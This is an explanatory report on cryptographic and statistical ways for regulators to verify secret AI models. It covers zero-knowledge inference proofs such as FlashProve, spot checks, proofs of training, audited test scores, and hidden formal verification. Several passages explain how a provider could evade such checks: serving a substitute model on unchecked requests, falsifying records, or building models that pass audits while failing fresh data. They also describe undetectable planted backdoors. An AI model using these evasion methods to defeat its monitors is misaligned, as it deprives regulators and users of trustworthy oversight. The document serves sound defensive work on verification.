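Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops proof systems. The measurements in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) show what each stage requires:

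1. The developer prepares an integer version of the model. Anthropic started from a third party's copy of Maverick with four bits per weight.
2. The developer commits to the weights, which takes 39 minutes. Each customer downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment once.
3. The proving program passes the weights through one graphics processor in layer-sized pieces. It needs 80 gigabytes of memory on that processor and about 290 gigabytes in the host computer, and it handles about 110 tokens a second.
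4. The customer checks the proof in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or in 21 seconds on one. No graphics processor is necessary.

The developer has to make a new commitment after about 16 million requests, because each proof reveals part of the encoded weights to the checker, and a commitment can keep the weights hidden for only a limited number of proofs. Sable, which lacks this protection, would reveal enough to reconstruct the whole model after about 19,000 proofs, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

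FlashProve would prove VerInf's 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds, more than 5,000 times faster than VerInf, though different hardware may explain some of the gap. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports that Anthropic credits its model Claude with the improvements, which came from new ways of applying known cryptographic tools. Proving times may well fall further.

Anthropic measured the overhead against vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running Maverick on eight H100 graphics processors. Proving took about 72 times as long per processor as serving overall, and 94 times as long at the heaviest load. A company that needs 1,000 processors to handle its requests would need another 72,000 to prove them all.

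That comparison covers only the reading of prompts, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Writing a token usually takes longer than reading one, so the overhead would be lower for long replies. The choice of baseline can also change the result considerably. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable takes 41 times as long as its own serving program takes to read a 4,096-token prompt. The overhead falls to 17 times when the program also writes 16 tokens, because the program writes slowly with that model.

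A single proof costs little, but proving every request is unaffordable because there are so many. *Sable* puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, using a graphics processor that rents for $2.50 an hour. A FlashProve proof of one 1,024-token request takes 9.3 seconds on an H100, which costs about 0.8 cents if the H100 rents for $3 an hour.

### What a FlashProve proof leaves out

The regulator's developer probably couldn't use FlashProve as it stands, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens and many conversations are far longer. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. In Sable's tests, one text of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long to prove as four texts of 4,096, and a text of 32,768 tokens didn't fit in the graphics processor's 96 gigabytes of memory.

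The proof also applies to the integer version of the model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. According to *Sable*, Anthropic found that FlashProve's preferred next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. Even at the lower rate, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout if the differences were independent. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that a provider swapped the model.

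To avoid false alarms, the developer has to serve the integer version to the public. *Sable* has the best measurements of what this costs, from its own integer version of Qwen2.5-32B:

| Measure | Comparison version | Integer version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (MMLU) | 83.2% correct at 16 bits | 81.8% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 88.6% correct at 16 bits | 88.0% |
| Writing speed with 32 requests at once | 542 tokens a second at 8 bits | 429 |
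| Time to read 32 prompts of 4,096 tokens | 14.6 seconds at 8 bits | 38.8 seconds |

A more precise attention calculation would recover about a third of the model's lost ability to predict text but increase proving time by an estimated 30 to 68 per cent. FlashProve did not measure task scores. A regulator that approves a model for use with FlashProve should examine the integer version, because small numerical differences might also change which requests the model refuses.

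FlashProve covers deterministic output, in which the model always picks its most likely token, but does not check random choices. Sable shows that a proof can also cover random choices made from a seed fixed in advance. Including them added less than 0.1 megabytes to Sable's proof and did not increase the time needed to produce it.

Anthropic's main test checked only one token per request, so a provider could get that token from the approved model and the rest of the reply from a cheaper one. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply at about the same speed, but it then accepts tokens that were not the model's top-ranked option, which leaves a dishonest provider some freedom over the wording. A reply that the provider cuts short also passes as a valid shorter reply, whereas Sable's proofs cover the rule that decides when to stop.

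FlashProve hides a model's weights but makes its architecture public, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. It works only for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many specialised parts. Anthropic published it as an unmaintained research prototype and has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

### A checker written in Lean

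A regulator who relies on a proof also relies on the program that checks it. Anthropic supplies a fast checker in C++ for everyday use and a much slower one in Lean as a reference. It used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and that the Lean checker accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ checker has no such guarantee, but it gave the same answer as the Lean checker on every test proof. A regulator could therefore use the C++ checker routinely and run the Lean one whenever a result is disputed.

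The program that produces the zero-knowledge proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it can't make a sound checker accept a false statement, but it might reveal part of the weights, so it is a greater risk to the developer than to the regulator.

Anthropic also warns that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code may not describe exactly the same system. As with Signal, people still have to read the formal statements, and Anthropic provides an interactive guide to help them.

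### Proving one reply in a thousand

A developer can deter cheating without proving every reply. If proving a reply costs 72 times as much as serving it, proving one reply in 1,000 adds 72/1,000, or about 7 per cent, to the computing bill. At FlashProve's highest measured overhead, proving the same share adds about 9 per cent.

Suppose a developer substitutes another model for 1 per cent of replies. By the formula for recomputation, 300 random checks have a chance of

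1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

of finding at least one substitution. With FlashProve, 300 proofs would take one H100 about 47 minutes. They would fill 5.6 gigabytes, and the regulator could check them all in an hour and a half.

At one check per 1,000 requests, those 300 checks cover 300,000 requests, about 3,000 of which went to the substitute. At a fixed checking rate, the chance of detection depends on the number of false replies, not their share of the traffic. If the developer sends m false replies, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^m.

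| False replies | Chance of detection when 1 request in 1,000 has a proof | Share of requests to prove for a 95% chance | Added computing cost at an overhead of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 26% | 1,860% |
| 50 | 5% | 5.8% | 420% |
| 300 | 26% | 1% | 72% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 7% |
| 30,000 | Almost certain | 0.01% | 0.7% |

Like recomputation, spot checks should expose large-scale substitution but would probably miss 50 false replies to a single customer. Raising the odds of catching those replies would cost several times as much as the service itself.

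The arithmetic also assumes that the developer can't steer the checks away from its false replies. That requires several conditions:

- **Fixed answers.** The developer commits to its prompts and replies before anyone draws the sample, for example by publishing one hash for each hour's records. Otherwise it could wait for the sample and rerun only those requests on the approved model.
- **An unpredictable draw.** The developer can neither guess nor influence which requests the regulator will pick.
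- **True and complete records.** Customers need a way to confirm that the published hash covers the replies they actually received. Without one, the developer could send one reply and record another.
- **No excuses.** A missing proof counts as a failure. If the developer could blame a crash, it would do so whenever a false reply came up.
- **A matching model.** The developer serves the integer version all the time, so that honest replies pass.

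A developer that only wants to save money has little reason to falsify its records, because it would have to run the approved model anyway to record a reply that would pass the check. A developer that wants to give somebody a more dangerous model might still accept the cost of running both.

Spot checks also raise a privacy problem. Checking a proof requires the prompt and the reply, so a regulator that checks a random sample can read some users' conversations. Customers could check their own replies instead and report failures. The regulator could also send its own requests through ordinary accounts, but the developer might recognise them.

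### Proofs of training

A training run takes far more computation than any reply. A frontier run can involve millions of steps, and each step also has to work backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight affected the errors. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that rate, a proof for a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion.

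Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, accept this estimate as fair for existing methods. One of these, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step for a 13-billion-parameter model, and covers only a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. Balan and colleagues add that proofs of training generally don't hide the training procedure, because the public part of the proof describes it.

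In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed checking random samples of the run instead of proving all of it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of the architecture, the training data and the starting weights.
2. An auditor picks random examples from the data. The developer proves that it carried out one complete training step on them, which shows that the hash describes a procedure that really runs.
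3. During training, the developer hashes six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. Independent devices hash the traffic between the servers, so the developer can't simply invent a consistent record.
4. The auditor freezes the record of hashes and only then draws a random step and random entries from its results. The developer reruns that step and proves that those entries follow from the committed model and data.

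The reduction in work comes mostly from checking only a sample of the entries. A product of two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices has about 268 million entries, and checking 4,605 of them takes about 58,000 times less work than checking them all. The design also includes a floating-point multiplication routine that takes about 11 times less work to prove than an ordinary program. Together these reduce the work by a factor of about 650,000, enough to cancel the overhead that Baker and colleagues estimated.

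If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss them all is at most about 10^−20. That figure applies only to the results the auditor chose. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the same checks miss the errors 63 per cent of the time. A developer could also cheat in a few steps, or hide 50 false replies among many honest ones, and hope that the auditor doesn't select any of them.

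The proofs could enforce a limit on computation. Each would carry a running total of operations and show that the total is still below the limit the developer declared at the start. Regulators applying rules such as the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would then have stronger evidence than the developer's word.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured some of the costs but have not built the system.

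| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Preparing intermediate results for hashing, with a test program | 1.6–3.3% | Apparently measured |
| Hashing with an optimised program | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated |
| Total overhead for the developer, 405-billion-parameter model | 2–10%, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run | Estimated |
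| Size of the combined proof | About 200 kilobytes | Estimated |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

The total leaves out the cost of answering the auditor's challenges, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to be a fraction of a percent of the training budget. They list 13 open problems and consider the riskiest to be producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass. They accept that failing to solve it could force them to redesign the protocol. They say nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with even a million parameters. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own description of earlier systems, which includes VeriLoRA, unless they mean ordinary training in floating-point arithmetic.

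The design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as Maverick, reinforcement learning, or training runs spread over several data centres, and the leading developers rely heavily on at least some of these. The 36-month estimate is therefore for a first version that would leave out much of what a regulator wants to check.

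### Why results have to repeat exactly

The developer has to rerun a step and get exactly the numbers it hashed earlier. If its processors add values in a different order the second time, rounding could change the hash and make an honest developer appear to have cheated.

Developers can make processors work in a fixed order, but this prevents some of the shortcuts that make training fast. The overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent applies when each processor computes whole layers. Very large models often need several processors to share the work within a layer, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that existing settings for repeatable results then reduce the bandwidth between processors by 64 to 89 per cent. They propose writing new software to avoid this. Until that software exists, their total of 2 to 10 per cent is too low for runs that split layers between processors.

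Repeating a run on different hardware is harder still. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a method for small models. The developer trains with extra precision and rounds the results at regular points, which removes most small differences. When a number lies so close to the boundary that two processors might round it differently, the developer records the direction of rounding and the auditor rounds the same way. Three types of graphics processor gave identical results for networks of 23 million and 117 million parameters. These networks are thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking replies by partly rerunning them, still treats reproducible results across different hardware as unsolved.

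FlashProve and Sable avoid the rounding problem by using integer arithmetic for replies. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reject integer arithmetic for training because they want to prove what the graphics processors actually computed. Freivalds' test and sumcheck then no longer work directly, since both depend on exact equations that rounding breaks, so the proposal checks individual entries instead. A version of sumcheck for approximate calculations might eventually restore the lost efficiency.

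### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Several methods try to identify a model without proofs or enclaves, and with little extra computation. In *TopLoc*, the provider sends a compressed record of some of the network's internal numbers with each reply. The checker runs the same model on the finished text and tests whether its own numbers are close enough, allowing for small rounding differences. This is faster than writing the reply because the checker can process all the reply's tokens at once.

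*TopLoc* reports that the record takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A 1,024-token reply therefore needs about 8 kilobytes, less than a two-thousandth of the size of a FlashProve proof. In the developers' own tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. These results are encouraging, but a provider might still be able to design a substitute that stays within the permitted difference. The checker also needs the weights, so a regulator could use the method on a secret model only inside an enclave or on machines in a sealed environment. In those settings it would suit recomputation, which has a known difficulty with rounding differences.

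*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces a full proof with checks on a sample of the computation. This avoids most of the proving work, but the guarantee becomes statistical, so a small enough change is more likely to escape detection. Using FlashProve on a sample of whole replies gives a full cryptographic guarantee for each reply checked, but it can miss a false reply outside the sample.

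*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds verification to services that hide the user's prompt from the provider, either by computing on encrypted data or by dividing the work among several parties. The check requires only a few extra tokens, but hiding the prompt takes a lot of computation, so the overhead is low only for customers who would use such a service anyway. The paper, citing zkLLM, describes zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. FlashProve's overhead is far lower, which weakens the case for accepting a statistical check instead of a proof when the weights have to stay secret.

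## What a confidential proof tells a regulator

A developer with nothing to hide could give the regulator its weights w and a proof that they have some property P. If the weights have to stay secret, the regulator holds only the commitment c. The developer then has to show that it knows weights w and a random number r for which

Com(w, r) = c and P(w)

For each reply y to a prompt x that the regulator checks, the developer must also prove that f(w, x) = y for the same w. The claim "this model has property P" then becomes "the model behind this commitment has property P, and it is the model in service", which depends on several links.

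| What has to be true | What supports it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The committed weights have property P | A zero-knowledge proof about w | P covers less than the regulator thinks |
| Everybody holds the same c | A public register of commitments | The developer gives some customers a different commitment |
| The proofs describe the program that runs | The developer serves the integer version | The developer serves a floating-point version that behaves slightly differently |
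| Replies come from the committed weights | A proof for every reply or for a random sample | Another model answers some of the unchecked requests |
| Nobody can forge a proof | Assumptions about curves, hashes or lattices | Somebody breaks the cryptography |

A commitment fixes the weights without identifying them. If the regulator's evaluators had the weights when they examined the model, they could have computed the commitment c themselves. Otherwise they know only what the developer proves about c. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a proof of inference ties a reply to whatever weights the provider committed to, but that it doesn't prove the provider did as much computation as the model's declared size suggests.

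### Proofs of test scores

A test score is one of the simplest properties to prove. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration for many kinds of model. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no conversation with the checker.) Their method works as follows:

1. The developer converts the model into a form that the proof system can handle and publishes a hash of the weights.
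2. It runs the model on a public set of questions and proves each answer.
3. It publishes the answers with their proofs, and anyone can work out the score.
4. A customer who later doubts a reply can challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights with the same hash.

The developer can answer customers at once and produce proofs only when someone requests them. South and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and other small models, including a language model built to imitate GPT-2.

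If the developer publishes every answer, a rival could train a copy of the system on them, and outsiders could look for faults that the test was not meant to measure. For example, a face-recognition system with a good overall score might do much better on white men than on everyone else. The developer can avoid both by adding another proof that computes the score and hides the individual answers, but the public can then no longer check the answers for such faults.

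*zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a confidential proof for large language models. The architecture, the test texts and the claimed score are public, while the weights and the intermediate results stay secret. The developer can also prove how two versions of a model compare.

### Commit first, then draw the questions

If the regulator draws 3,000 requests at random from the forbidden class and the developer proves that the committed model refused them all, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, by the same formula as for the 500 secret requests. At FlashProve's measured speed, one graphics processor would produce the proofs in about eight hours.

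The figure applies only to requests drawn in the same way. If all 3,000 were in English, for example, it would be little guide to requests in other languages. The calculation also assumes that the developer could not prepare for the test requests.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider can cheat an audit if it knows the audit data before committing to a model. The models built for the study passed an audit with over 99 per cent accuracy but got fewer than 30 per cent of fresh examples from the same source right. The cryptography worked, and the proofs were true of the audit data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reliably expose the cheating. Of nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues examined, six were at least partly vulnerable, some because their descriptions allow public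 test data.

The remedy is to fix the order of events. The developer commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and only then does the developer produce its proof. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and lets the model pass if its rate on n examples is at most t + δ. Luck and colleagues show that a model that passes has a true error rate of at most t + 2δ, except with probability at most

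2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 examples and δ at 2 percentage points, that probability is about 0.07 per cent. If t is 5 per cent, the pass mark is 7 per cent and the guarantee is 9 per cent. Halving δ takes four times as many examples. The regulator's test of refusals gives a tighter limit with fewer questions because it allows no failures.

In an ordinary proof of a test score, the developer has to read the questions to run the model on them. It could then train the next version to handle them, so new questions are reliable for only one audit. Luck and colleagues think an audit that reuses test data is unlikely to be secure if the developer has learned much of that data. A regulator therefore has reason to keep its questions secret even during the test if it has a limited stock of expert-written ones, and also if the questions describe an attack. It could run the test in an enclave or use one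 of the encrypted methods described below.

### Sharing the work of scoring

Somebody also has to decide whether each reply is a refusal, which may take an expert. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how the developer can do most of this work even if the regulator doesn't trust the developer. In the simplest version, the regulator sends the questions, the developer returns a score of 0 or 1 for each reply, and the regulator checks a random few by scoring them itself.

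This works because a developer has to falsify at least 1 per cent of the scores to shift the average by one percentage point, and 300 random checks would probably expose that, as with spot checks on replies. In general, to detect a difference of g, the regulator needs a number of fresh questions proportional to 1/g² but has to score only a number of them proportional to 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that help from the developer cannot reduce the number of fresh questions needed when failure rates are not close to 0 or 1.

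If a program generates the questions from a random number that neither side controls, such as a lottery draw, the regulator has to generate and score only a few itself. But the result applies to generated questions, which may differ from what real users ask.

Honest scorers may disagree too. If they give opposite verdicts on a share ρ of replies, the protocol of Couteau and colleagues works only when g is more than 2ρ. To check a failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the developer and the regulator would have to disagree on fewer than one reply in 2,000, which is difficult when they are judging something as vague as whether a reply helps with an attack.

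### Test questions in the training data

A high benchmark score means less if the model was trained on the questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) presents a statistical test for such contamination. It applies to benchmarks whose questions could be listed in any order. A model that wasn't trained on the benchmark file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones, so a clearly higher probability for the published order is evidence of contamination. A negative result doesn't rule out contamination, because the model may have been trained on the questions in another order or form.

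It is harder to show that a model trained on one particular text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the accuser must show how unlikely the evidence would be if the developer had not used the text. Measuring this would require knowing the rest of the training data or doing another expensive training run without the text. They recommend planting specially made text in advance, marking one's data, or getting the model to reproduce the text.

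A developer can't use a training log to prove that a model was trained without a disputed item. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer can construct a plausible log that leaves out the item, and could prove in zero knowledge that the log is computed correctly. Such a log shows only that training without the item could have produced a similar model.

Records made during the training run are better evidence. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a chain of records that the developer can add to but not alter, which a checker can use to test whether a given item was used in training. When the training data and the model are both open, the checker can detect undeclared data and declared data that the developer left out. When only the weights are open, the checker can detect only undeclared data, such as test questions. The method offers neither check for a model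 that outsiders can reach only through an API, which is the regulator's case.

### Hiding a proof that no fault exists

Even a perfectly run test covers only a sample. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Formal verification doesn't rely on samples, and in principle a developer can do it in zero knowledge. It finds an ordinary proof π on its own machines, then proves that it knows w, r and π for which

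Com(w, r) = c and Check(w, π) = accept

Only the check has to run inside the zero-knowledge proof, not the much harder search for π.

ZKUNSAT, which Ning Luo and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this for logical formulas. To check a program for a fault, verification tools often construct a formula that can be satisfied only if the fault exists. Proving the formula unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true, therefore rules out the fault. For example, a formula that requires "a or b", "not a or b", and "not b" is unsatisfiable because the first two conditions together imply b, whether a is true or false, which contradicts the third.

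A real proof has a long sequence of such steps, each combining two earlier conditions. ZKUNSAT represents a condition as a polynomial that is zero at the numbers standing for its parts. If 2 stands for a and 3 stands for b, "a or b" becomes (z − 2)(z − 3). Each step then becomes a set of equations between polynomials, and the developer can prove that the committed numbers satisfy them. The developer also hides which earlier conditions each step uses, but the checker still learns the number of steps and the size of the largest condition.

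Memory is the main limit on hidden checking. In *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) ran ZKUNSAT on 510 proofs from a 2002 solver competition. It finished 220 and ran out of memory, at 32 gigabytes, on the other 290. Modern solvers write long chains of steps as one line, but ZKUNSAT has to commit to every intermediate result. Handling each chain as a unit saves memory but reveals the chain's length, so Karthikeyan and colleagues pad short chains and split long ones until all have 16 steps. Their method certified about 62 per cent more proofs. Hidden checking is still far behind today's solvers, which handle formulas with millions of variables.

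*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) uses ZKUNSAT to prove that two circuits compute the same function, and *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) extends ZKUNSAT's method to formulas with "for every" and "there exists". *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) applies zero knowledge to model checking, another branch of formal verification.

In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh presented zkPi, which does the same for Lean. The developer keeps the proof of a public theorem secret, but proves that a checker following Lean's rules would accept it. In their tests, zkPi handled about 58 per cent of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14 per cent of those in its main mathematical library. The proofs of these theorems are tiny compared with the proofs of several million lines that AI agents wrote in 2026.

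An ordinary theorem about a program includes the program, so a developer who wants to keep the program secret has to hide more than the proof. The theorem would have to refer to "the program behind cryptographic commitment c" instead, and the developer would also have to prove that the code it verified matches c.

### Fairness and robustness of hidden networks

The same idea was first applied to neural networks in very small examples. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) was designed to let a bank prove to a loan applicant that its decision did not depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex. The certificate is a distance ε such that any two applicants whose other data lie within ε of this applicant's get the same decision, whatever their sex.

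FairProof reduces this to local robustness. It fixes the applicant's sex to each possible value, finds a lower limit on the distance to the nearest point where the decision changes, and takes the smallest result. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions, and the decision follows a linear rule in each. FairProof starts in the applicant's region and moves outward through neighbouring regions until it meets a boundary between approval and rejection, and the bank proves each step. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, so Yadav and colleagues tested only networks with two hidden layers of up to 8 units.

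Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, reached 47 million parameters by proving a different kind of fairness. They put an upper limit on the gap in approval rates between two groups:

|P(approved | group 0) − P(approved | group 1)|

The limit depends on the weights and on summary statistics about the two groups, such as their average incomes, which a census may supply. Each layer can multiply a difference between its inputs by at most a certain factor, and the developer proves those factors. The result holds for any population that fits the statistics, so the developer doesn't have to run the model on a test set. But a limit built from worst cases can be loose, and every model satisfies a limit of 1 or more.

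*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining formal verification with confidentiality. Its system, PANDA, proves in zero knowledge that CROWN's bounds are correct. The developer runs CROWN in plaintext on its own machines, commits to the weights and every intermediate bound, and then proves that each step follows from the last.

CROWN encloses each activation function between two lines, and choosing them takes a search. PANDA leaves the search outside the proof and proves only that the chosen lines enclose the function. For ReLU, the upper line has to meet the function at both ends of the interval. Because ReLU only bends upwards, the line then lies on or above it everywhere in between, so two equations are enough to check the upper line. S-shaped functions need checks at up to four points: the two ends of the interval and the two places where the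 curve is as steep as the line. Revealing whether each of those two places lies inside the interval would leak something about the weights, so Zhong and colleagues devised conditions that don't depend on whether it does.

| System | What it proves | Largest network tested | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One applicant's result does not depend on a sensitive attribute | Two hidden layers, with 8 and 2 units | About a minute on one set of credit data | Seconds |
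| FairZK | A limit on the gap in approval rates | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | |
| PANDA | A picture keeps its label under small changes | 2.9 million parameters | 226 seconds with ReLU | 10 seconds |

PANDA also handled the small sentence classifiers from the verification competition. Each proof took 20 to 23 seconds to produce and less than a second to check. A developer could therefore keep a small request filter secret and still prove some of its properties.

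### How the costs combine

Verifying a network takes many times more computation than running it, and hiding the weights multiplies the computation again. For a network with m layers of n units, running it once takes a number of steps roughly proportional to mn², while CROWN needs about m²n³. Verification therefore multiplies the work by something like mn, or about 4,000 for PANDA's largest ReLU network. CROWN took 0.44 seconds on that network and the proof took 226 seconds, a further factor of 500 or so. Checking the proof took about 22 times as long as running CROWN, which a regulator could do directly if it could see the weights.

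If proving time kept growing in proportion to m²n³, a simple network with 100 layers of 10,000 units, or about 10 billion parameters, would take around four years on one processor core, or a day and a half if the work were spread perfectly over 1,000 cores. But CROWN's bounds would probably be too loose at that size to prove anything, so for deep networks, loose bounds look like a more serious obstacle than the computing time needed to hide them. Branch and bound could tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into cases, but the developer would have to prove every case and hide how many there were.

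Zhong and colleagues timed versions of PANDA's protocols that don't yet hide the data, and they estimate that hiding it would increase proving time by a small constant factor. Their program uses the BN254 curve, which the Ethereum Foundation no longer considers secure. The guarantee applies to an integer version of the network's bounds, and they checked only by experiment that this version agrees with the original. They mention a rival system, Azkaban, that accounts for rounding rigorously but has slower and larger proofs.

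### Secrets on both sides

PANDA makes the tested input public, but SecureCROWN, the system presented in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026), hides it as well. SecureCROWN lets a model's owner and a data owner compute CROWN's bounds together, so that each learns only the final result. Verification took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection, and the results matched those of ordinary verification.

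This would suit a regulator that wants to keep its questions secret, but the privacy guarantee depends on both sides following the protocol, and a developer under investigation may not follow it. The computation also leaves no proof that a third party could check later.

Another way to protect the questions is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The regulator would encrypt its questions, the developer would run the model on them, and only the regulator could read the replies. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) notes that recent work has scaled encrypted inference to language models with 8 billion parameters. The encryption relies on structured lattices, in which Anthropic now has less long-term confidence. The developer would also have to prove that it used the committed model.

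Here network verification can help the cryptography. The usual encryption scheme for this purpose can add and multiply but cannot compute ReLU, so designers replace ReLU with a polynomial that resembles it over a limited range. On inputs from −1 to 1, for example,

p(t) = (t + 1)²/4

is never more than 0.25 away from ReLU. But if t is 10, ReLU gives 10 and p gives 30.25. Applying p twice more turns this into 244 and then about 15,000, while ReLU would still give 10. One number outside the range can therefore ruin the whole reply, and the server can't see that anything has gone wrong.

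Designers usually estimate the range by trying sample inputs. Kern, Manino and colleagues show in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) that this is unsafe. Small changes to ordinary pictures corrupted up to 47 per cent of one image classifier's results. They instead use bound propagation to find limits that no permitted input can exceed, and fit each polynomial to those limits. This rules out overflow from the approximation for every permitted input. They also calculate a limit on how far the polynomial network's output can differ from the original's.

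The results depend heavily on the activation function. For a handwritten-digit classifier with four layers of 256 units, the proven limit on the difference was 0.0003 with GELU, a smooth function, and 2.93 with ReLU. Both versions kept their accuracy, and one encrypted run took 39 seconds. For a larger photo classifier, accuracy fell from 77 to 65 per cent with one set of polynomials and to 75 per cent with more complex ones. Kern and colleagues expect their bounds to become looser for deeper networks. Their proof does not cover the small random noise that encryption adds.

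### What still leaks

Most of these systems hide the weights but make the architecture public. *TeleSparse* (2025) describes this as the usual assumption, and PANDA discloses the size of every layer. But a frontier developer's architecture is also a trade secret. Zhong and colleagues suggest adding dummy layers to disguise the dimensions, but the developer would have to include those layers in every proof.

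A proof's size and the time taken to produce it can also reveal information. FairProof reveals how many boundaries between regions it crossed before reaching the answer, and its proving time depends on that number. ZKUNSAT reveals the length of the hidden argument. A developer can pad every proof to the same size and release it after a fixed delay, but easy cases then take as much time and computation as hard ones.

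Results that are harmless alone may reveal more together. If a developer proves its total score on 500 questions and later its total on 499 of them, subtracting one from the other reveals the hidden result for the remaining question. Likewise, each FairProof certificate gives a lower limit on how far an applicant is from a different decision, and thousands of certificates could help a rival map the boundary between the bank's approvals and rejections. Zero knowledge protects the secrets behind each result but not what the results reveal in combination, so the developer and the regulator still have to limit how many they publish.

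### What stays outside the proof

A proof about c gives no information about models that the developer hasn't declared. The developer could use another model internally, or serve one under a different name, without making any statement false. Finding such models takes inspectors, whistleblowers and monitors at the data centre.

Proofs about training data have the same limit. If a developer proves that no test question appears in the data it committed to, the questions may still have reached the model through rewritten copies or through starting weights from an earlier training run. Starting from agreed random weights would prevent the latter. Whether the proof can rule out rewritten copies depends on how the regulator defines a copy.

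A proof can also establish the wrong property. A lender that rejects every applicant has no gap in approval rates between groups, and a classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust. Anyone with access to the model would notice either fault within minutes, but a regulator that sees only a commitment and a valid proof has to anticipate the fault and ask for another proof that rules it out.
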